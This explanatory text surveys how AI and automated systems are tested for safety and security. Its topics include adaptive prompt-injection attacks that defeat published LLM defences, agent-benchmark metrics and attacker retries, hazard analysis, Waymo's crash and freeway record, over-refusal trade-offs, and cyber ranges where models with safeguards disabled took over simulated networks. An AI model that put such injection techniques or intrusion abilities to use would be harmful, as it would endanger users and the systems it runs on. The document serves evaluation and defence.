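The easiest security test is to run a fixed collection of known attacks and count how many succeed. The test is repeatable and useful for finding regressions, but it is weak evidence of security because a developer can block those attacks without fixing the weakness they exploit.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples aimed at image classifiers. The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient, which attack programs use to decide which pixels to change. Adversarial examples still existed for these seven defences, and the researchers found ways to reach them, defeating six of the defences completely and the other partly.

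An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or adjusts to get around a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers had forgotten the need to test defences this way, and used adaptive attacks to test 12 recent ones. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a batch of attacks, scores how close each came to success, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers used three kinds of program, based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked every successful attack by hand to make sure that it hadn't just exploited a flaw in the scoring.

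The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
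| PIGuard | Uses a second model to detect injected instructions | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the model with a harmless task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The two kinds of test give very different results. Fixed attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

People were still better attackers than programs. On a subset of the scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people competed with one program. Even so, a system that withstands an automated attack can still fail against a human red team, a group that tries to break a system with its owner's permission.

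These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence and gave it generous computing power. They also gave attacks on the detectors access to confidence scores that a real attacker might not get. The study still refutes the original claims that almost nothing got through. The researchers accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. No test of this kind can prove that a defence works, so the best available evidence is that skilled people tried hard to break it and failed.

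### How AgentDojo measures prompt injection

AgentDojo is a widely used test of prompt injection in agents. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues made 629 security cases by combining tasks and goals within each setting. They placed the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations.

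The benchmark reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Suppose the refund agent, which has a benign utility of 92%, is tested on 500 security cases. It handles the request correctly and ignores the hidden instruction in 430, obeys the instruction in 20, and makes some other mistake in 50. Its utility under attack is 86% and the attack success rate is 4%. All three figures matter, because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

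A program decides each result by checking the state of the simulated world, for example whether the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too.

An attack success rate can also be low because the model is incompetent. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. The figures are now out of date, since the best model then solved less than 66% of the tasks. The AgentDojo paper also warned that the benchmark's built-in attacks were generic and that users should add adaptive ones. Even so, many later papers reported results only for the built-in attacks.

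### Results from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) shows how much a result depends on the test. All the results below are for this model.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Single attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on several kinds of task | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Trained attacker, coding | 200 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
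| The same, with injection safeguards | 200 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Trained attacker, controlling a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Attacks on web browsing | 10 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 |
| The same, with injection safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The fixed attacks come from public competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan, which also built the attacking program for the coding test. Gray Swan trained that program on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic reasonably calls this easier for the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target, and repeated attempts risk detection.

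In the coding test, the safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but an attacker who got 200 tries still succeeded in 36 scenarios, down from 38. The safeguards would therefore help a great deal against someone who gets one try, but very little against someone who can keep trying. No attack succeeded in the browsing test, which is encouraging, but with 110 scenarios the true share of vulnerable ones could still be almost 3%. The testers had also developed those attacks against an older model.

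When a filter detects a request that might involve hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't quite prove that Fable 5.1 resists such attacks, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. But the filter, which was meant to prevent misuse, had exposed users to a different kind of misuse, and testing the new model alone would have missed this.

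#### Comparing published figures

On the fixed attacks, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Such rankings go out of date as the attacks change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September figure is 4.8%, after Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new attacks probably explain much of the increase, but other details of the test also changed.

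The number of attempts is just as important. Cross writes that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. If 2.87% is the chance that one indirect attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is 35%. An owner can't compare OpenAI's figure for indirect injections with Anthropic's without knowing how many attempts OpenAI's tests allowed.

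Real attempts aren't independent, so the simple formula can overstate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail every time in others, so testers can only learn the success rate for 100 attempts by making that many.

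Results for one kind of task are also a poor guide to results for another. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test with 200 attempts, but succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt when the model controlled a computer screen. By September, with a newer model and a stronger attacker, the model was more vulnerable in coding, and attacks rarely succeeded when it controlled a screen.

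Most of these numbers come from companies that sell the models. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complain that Anthropic disclosed weaker resistance to injection beneath a reassuring headline. Security firms have the opposite incentive. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells protection, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. A buyer should probably trust neither headline and check how many attempts were made, what kind of attacker was used and which safeguards were in place.

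### Code that works but isn't secure

Language models now write a large share of new software, and functional tests can miss its security faults because, like accuracy tests, they do not include the inputs an attacker would use. Suppose a model writes a web page where customers can look up their orders. Every test logs in as a customer, requests that customer's own order and gets the right answer. These tests all pass even if the code never checks who owns an order, in which case anyone who enters a different order number can read a stranger's address.

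Researchers have measured this gap since the first coding assistants appeared. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 studies of qualities other than correctness. Security was the most common subject, at 33.6%. In an early experiment cited in the review, about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot contained vulnerable patterns. The prompts deliberately covered high-risk situations, so ordinary code would probably have done better. Another cited study found weaknesses in 27.3% of generated code.

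*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and then tests current models. The review's most direct evidence comes from BaxBench, a benchmark that runs real attacks against server programs written by models. The attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that had passed their functional tests. In Kadam's own experiments, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects. By comparison, the best system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, which checks only whether the code works.

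Among the 13 models that Kadam compared, the more capable ones wrote more secure code, so the gap may narrow. Asking for security isn't a reliable fix, because most working solutions in earlier SusVibes tests were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability. Techniques meant to improve security reduced warnings from automated code checkers far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. A developer who judges a technique only by those warnings may think it made the code harder to attack when it didn't.

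### Security and usefulness

A stricter defence usually blocks more honest users. The injection detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. False alarms make up a larger share of blocked requests when attacks are rare. If 100 of the refund agent's 100,000 monthly requests contain injections, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of honest requests will block 90 attacks and 1,998 honest requests, so about 96% of the requests it blocks will be honest.

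Not every defence has this trade-off. Several others in AgentDojo slightly increased the number of tasks completed when there was no attack, perhaps because they put more emphasis on the user's request. A tester should therefore measure each defence's effect on honest requests, including ones that look suspicious, such as a customer writing "ignore my previous message, I found the receipt".

### Limiting what the system can do

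Many security engineers prefer to limit an agent's permissions so that a successful prompt injection can do little damage. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If so, the agent's owner should plan for some injections to succeed.

AgentDojo includes a simple version of this approach. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the model selects the tools the task needs, and the harness removes the rest. An agent that is only summarising emails then has no tool for sending one. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, a particularly good result among the defences tested, though the attacks weren't designed to get around it. The defence can't help when the task requires the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the security cases. It also fails if the agent can't determine in advance which tools it will need, or if the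 attacker only wants to influence its answer, for example by making it recommend a particular hotel.

Limits on an agent's actions have to cover every way of performing them. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of the 157 open-source agent projects they studied offer several overlapping ways to perform sensitive actions. Of these, 142 have approval or authorisation controls, though few test them against attacks. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from 100 papers on agents for security work that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet set firm limits on the agents' authority.

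The 7.5% figure understates the case for permissions. A limit written in ordinary code holds no matter what the model has read, and a tester can check it with a few exact cases, such as refunds of $200 and $201. No comparable test exists for a model's judgement. But limits reduce the damage from an attack more than its likelihood, so the owner still needs to test the model on every action the limits allow.

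The refund agent needs its refund tool, but its harness could restrict refunds to the card used for the purchase, cap them at the purchase price, and allow only one automated decision per order. A hidden instruction could then no longer send repeated $199 refunds to a stranger. A fraudster whose attack works 1% of the time would have to place about 100 orders of $40 each, spending $4,000, to gain one wrongful $40 refund. However, a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses could not ask it again and would have to wait for a member of staff.

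## Testing safety through hazards, scenarios and failure rates

A system can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. Engineers who build cars, trains and industrial machines have tested for this kind of harm for decades. They start with a possible harm and work backwards to a test, whereas an accuracy test starts with whatever cases are in the test set.

### From a hazard to a test

A hazard is something a system could do, or fail to do, that might lead to harm, such as a car not braking for a person in the road. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. They then write a requirement that would make the risk acceptable, and test whether the system meets it.

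For the refund agent, one hazard is a large refund that nobody is owed. Suppose such a refund would typically be $5,000 and the owner could afford one a month. At 100,000 requests a month, the requirement is then no more than one wrongful large refund per 100,000 requests. This is a demanding requirement for a language model, which is why the owner also set the $200 limit. The analysis should also cover the staff who approve larger refunds, because the limit only helps if they read the requests.

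Carmakers use a more formal version from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, from 1 to 4 for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and from 1 to 3 for how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm. The standard has a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means the strictest level, D, and 7 means the mildest, A. Complete brake failure is rated 3 + 4 + 3, which makes it level D. If almost every driver could cope with the fault, the third rating would be 1 and the total would be 8, or level B. That lower rating doesn't apply to a driverless car, because it has no driver to avoid the harm.

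The same order of work suits language models. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) maps each of six kinds of risk to tests. For an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software, one risk is that it gives medical advice. A tester would count this as a failure even if the advice was correct.

### Malfunctions and misjudgements

ISO 26262 adapts a more general standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. Both deal with functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctions. Engineers estimate how often each part breaks, add backups and self-checks, and inject faults to see whether the system handles them. For equipment that runs continuously, the strictest level of IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

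ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from foreseeable misuse and from a system that works as intended but isn't good enough for the situation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported an example of the second kind, in which nothing in the car has broken, to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross.

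Learned perception falls largely under ISO 21448 for the same reason. A pedestrian detector that misses someone is still running the calculation that its training produced, so a self-check would find no fault, and a backup computer with the same model would miss the same person. ISO 26262 still applies to the chip and memory that the detector runs on, because a memory fault could corrupt the model.

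Engineers using ISO 21448 divide situations into those they know to be hazardous, those they know to be safe, and those they haven't thought of. They can test and fix the known hazards one by one. Unknown hazards are harder to address because no requirement or test case covers them.

Two newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both car standards to AI components, with guidance on safety requirements, training data and checks after release. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI in any industry. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes by whether engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to them unchanged, with extra measures, or not at all.

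### Two pedestrian detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose a carmaker tests two detectors on 10,000 photographs, each showing one pedestrian.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by day, out of 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Missed at night, out of 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 90 (9%) |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% |

In a taxi that meets half its pedestrians at night, detector A would still miss 1% of pedestrians, but detector B would miss about 4.6%. The average depends on the mix of cases, as it did for the refund agent's English and Spanish requests. Wiesbrock (2026) therefore argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that test cases must appear in the same proportions as in use, or that testers must reweight the results to match.

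Matching the proportions corrects the average, but some misses can do more harm than others. A miss could kill a person directly ahead but hardly matters for someone on the pavement 80 metres away.

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 13.4 metres a second and needs about 13 metres to stop under hard braking. If a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead, the car has about two seconds to detect them before it must brake. A detector that checks ten images a second checks about 20 in that time. If it has an independent 1% chance of missing the pedestrian in each image, it will practically never miss them in all 20. But if it can't distinguish the pedestrian's dark coat from a dark hedge, it may fail 20 times in a row. A test on unrelated photographs gives the same 1% miss rate in both cases, so a safety test has to use whole encounters.

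### How many clean trials a low failure rate requires

Serious failures should be rare, so a test may well contain none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

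If the refund agent made no wrongful large refund in its 500 test cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 a month. This is too optimistic if few cases gave the agent a chance to make the mistake. If only 50 involved an order above $200, the true rate for those orders could be as high as about 6%.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. At 5 cents each, the trials would cost $15,000 in model fees, which some companies could afford. Writing 300,000 realistic and varied requests would be harder, and repeating 500 cases 600 times each would not give independent trials.

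The test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the tester would need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim. The result applies to only one configuration, so a new model or new instructions could require repeating the test.

### Proving safety by driving

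Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate) to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety before release by test driving alone and would need other methods.

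Companies released self-driving cars anyway, and Waymo's had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is nearly the 275 million miles in the calculation, but it doesn't establish how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. The calculation assumes an unchanging system and uses a death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's cars drive mainly on city streets and their software changes often. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

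Injuries are much more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 125 million miles are enough to estimate an injury rate to within 20% if it is similar to that of human drivers. Nobody can estimate the rate for every fleet, because companies don't have to publish their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo does so.

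Waymo defends releasing cars before the evidence is complete by citing another RAND study, which found that releasing cars early, when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a good argument against waiting for perfection, but it assumes the cars are at least slightly safer, which is hard for a developer to show before release.

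### Scenarios and simulation

Most miles driven are uneventful, so testers can learn more per mile by focusing on difficult situations. They first define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is meant for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves this domain for driverless cars. A regulatory filing by Waymo includes a written statement and a map of the domain approved in November 2025.

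Within the domain, testers describe scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The scenario has parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the distance between them, and the lighting. A simulator can run it with thousands of combinations of values and record whether the car hits anyone and how close it comes. Testers also need a fair standard for passing, since some collisions are unavoidable. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger.

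Scenarios can also come from real crashes. Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make, because those mistakes don't occur in human drivers' crashes.

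#### Searching for failures

Testing every combination of parameters is wasteful when most are easy. A search program can run a scenario, measure how close the car came to a collision, and change the parameters to bring it closer. This resembles the automated attacks in security testing, except that the search should stay within situations that could plausibly occur. It can find a failure in hours that road tests might not encounter for years. However, 40 collisions found this way can't be used to estimate how often they would happen on the road, because the program was looking for them.

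#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling solves this problem by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then correcting for it:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a simulated situation, I is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the situation on the road, and q is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians involves someone in dark clothes stepping out at night, and the tester raises this to 1 in 2 in the simulation. Each collision in this situation then gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 1/5,000. If the car has 40 such collisions in 1,000 simulated encounters and no others, the estimated rate is 40 / (1,000 × 5,000), or 8 per million encounters. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 5 million encounters to see 40 collisions.

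The estimate is only as accurate as p. If dark clothes at night are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true collision rate is about ten times the estimate. Wiesbrock proposes a way to build p for a complicated domain, using automatic trains as an example. Experts specify how common each condition is and how conditions depend on each other, for instance that it is warmer in summer, and an algorithm calculates the joint probabilities. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect and update. But a situation that nobody listed still has a probability of zero in the model, even if it can happen on the track.

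#### The gap between simulation and the road

The main weakness of simulation is that it can misrepresent the real world. Simulated pedestrians may be easier to recognise than real ones, simulated tyres may grip too well, and simulated drivers may be too polite. Replaying recordings of real journeys makes the images more realistic, but the other road users then only repeat their recorded movements. If the car under test brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind won't react.

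Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same scenario in the simulator and on a closed track, then comparing the results. Agreement gives more assurance about the scenarios they tried than about the rare ones they couldn't stage. Road experience is therefore still needed to check the simulator and to find situations it lacks.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

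Waymo did this analysis itself, but its methods have passed peer review, and other researchers can download the data. Waymo took the human crash rate from police reports and adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74% instead of 82%.

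The average combines results that differ widely by city and type of crash. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. They had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes.

IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. Its researchers relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and had to judge from each description whether a person would have reported the crash. Both studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate.

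### The freeway ban

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo describes the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and Rivers (2026) reports the later ones in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
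| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

California's DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations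 of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo said that in the May incidents its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Nothing had malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 driving systems in the recall had this defect, whereas a worn part typically affects a small share of vehicles. The cars run the same software, which also explains how seven of them could make the same mistake on the same day.

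#### How both can be true

The crash analysis and the ban concern different roads. The human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison exclude freeways, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The 82% reduction on city streets is therefore poor evidence of how safely its cars drive through freeway construction zones.

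They also measure different things. A car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone puts them in danger but adds nothing to the crash count. Even if the incidents were independent, 11 without an injury are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an injury risk as high as 24% per incident.

A rare but serious problem can also have little effect on a large average. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in under six weeks amount to about one in every 260,000 rides. If all 11 had injured someone, adding them to the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's analysis would have lowered the 82% only to 81%. The DMV could therefore accept every number in the analysis and still have good reason to keep the cars off freeways.

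The analysis also pools miles driven by many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that these constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo replies that separating the versions would leave too few miles for each. Both are right, so crash records can't replace tests of each new version. Waymo says the analysis isn't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, which it decides separately before each release.

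#### Testing whether a fix worked

Waymo's June update was meant to help its cars better recognize construction zones and slow down near them. It may have helped, but it didn't prevent the autumn incidents. Koopman had already argued after the spring incidents, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, that Waymo's quick fixes tended not to last. For instance, the measures Waymo took after the April incidents in Phoenix did not stop its cars from driving between cones in the Bay Area a month later.

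NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes another example, in which a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software later that year. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that regulators are investigating whether the update failed, because most of the known violations happened after it.

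If a developer tests a fix only by replaying the original incidents, the fix may handle those and little else. A better test would vary the cones, signs, lighting, lane layout and surrounding traffic, and withhold some combinations from the engineers who write the fix. Waymo has so far responded to the autumn incidents by keeping driverless cars off freeways altogether. Reducing the operational design domain loses Waymo business, but the result is easy to verify from a map.

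To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, it is testing on freeways elsewhere with specialists behind the wheel. To show with 95% confidence that its cars would enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, they would have to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any. Simulation could supply most of these closures if the simulated cones and signs cause the same software errors as real ones.

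## Testing the safety of general-purpose models and agents

A driverless taxi has one job, so its engineers can list the ways it might hurt someone and define the roads and weather it is meant for. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't do either with much confidence, because users decide what to use it for, from drafting a will to running a company's servers. For cars, ISO 21448 treats the hazards that nobody has thought of as a separate group. For a general-purpose model, this group could be by far the largest.

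The refund agent has a narrower job, but its owner would still struggle to complete the list. They would include wrongful refunds and leaked addresses, but might not think of a customer who writes, "My son drank some of this cleaner, so I'd like to return the rest." Under the returns policy, the agent should decline a refund for an opened bottle. If it did only that, it would pass its functional test while ignoring a child who had drunk cleaner.

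Developers therefore test for broad kinds of behaviour as well as for particular hazards. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do if it tries) from its propensities (what it tends to do). For example, a model may be able to explain how to build a weapon but refuse to do so.

| Test | What it measures | Bad result |
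|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Propensity to help with harmful requests | Helping with a harmful request, or refusing a harmless one |
| Dangerous capability | Ability to do serious damage | A high score |
| Conduct | Propensity to break rules during an ordinary task | An action that nobody authorised |
| Group | Whether several agents act as safely as one | A less safe outcome than a single agent produces |

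### Refusal tests

A refusal test contains harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but a crude filter might react to the word "kill". For the refund agent, a harmful example might be a request for a receipt for a lamp the customer never bought, and the similar harmless example would be a request for a copy of a real receipt.

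The tester reports separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would make no errors on the harmful ones. Suppose two versions of the refund agent each receive 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless requests that resemble them. Version A helps with 4 of the harmful requests and refuses 50 of the harmless ones. Version B helps with 12 of the harmful requests and refuses 6 of the harmless ones. Version B makes fewer mistakes overall, 18 compared with 54.

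The better choice depends on how common each kind of request is and how much harm each mistake does. If customers send 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that look similar each month, A would help with 2 harmful requests and turn away 250 honest customers, while B would help with 6 and turn away 30. If the harmful requests are for fake receipts, B is probably better, because it would serve 220 more customers while helping with only four more fake receipts. If the harmful requests were about making nerve gas, A would be better.

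Companies often publish a model's refusal rate for harmful requests or for harmless ones, but not both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Without the refusal rates for harmless security questions, readers can't tell how much of that drop came from refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers high-risk, so two testers could get different refusal rates from the same model.

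Grading is difficult because a model can apologize and then supply the dangerous details, or agree to help and write something useless. The grader has to judge whether the answer would have helped the requester, which takes some expertise when the subject is chemistry or hacking. The test also covers only what a model writes in reply to a harmful request, so it gives little information about what an agent does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

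### Dangerous-capability tests

In a dangerous-capability test, testers ask a model to do something harmful in a contained setting, usually with its safeguards off. They do this to find out how much damage the model could do if the safeguards failed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

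AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Planting a weakness guarantees that a solution exists, but then the test can't show whether a model would find a weakness that the designers had missed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the new range is meant to test this. However, a failure is hard to interpret, since there might have been no way in at all.

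The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the network's Windows systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems by recovering one hash, or scrambled form, of the administrator's password.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
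| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | | |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. With 12 successes in 12 independent runs, the model's true success rate on this range is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The five hours in the headline can't be typical, given the median.

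That rate applies only under AISI's conditions, some of which made the attack easier. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists them from the technical report.

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' safeguards | Overstates what users of the public versions could do |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to an attack | Made the attack easier |
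| A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | Removed a stage of the attack |
| One of Windows' built-in defences was off | Probably made the attack easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear |
| The models had no human help and a limited budget | Made the attack harder |

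The models invented techniques during the attack, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The router error alone doesn't explain their success, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never got in. But a real company's security staff would have had 15 hours to notice the typical attack, and AISI did not test whether they would have stopped it.

A successful break-in shows that a model has the ability, but a failed attempt is much less informative because the tester may have given the model too little time or poor tools. AISI points out that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, and developers have a motive to read too much into it.

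An attacker can keep trying, so the share of challenges a model solves at least once indicates the danger better than its average success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once.

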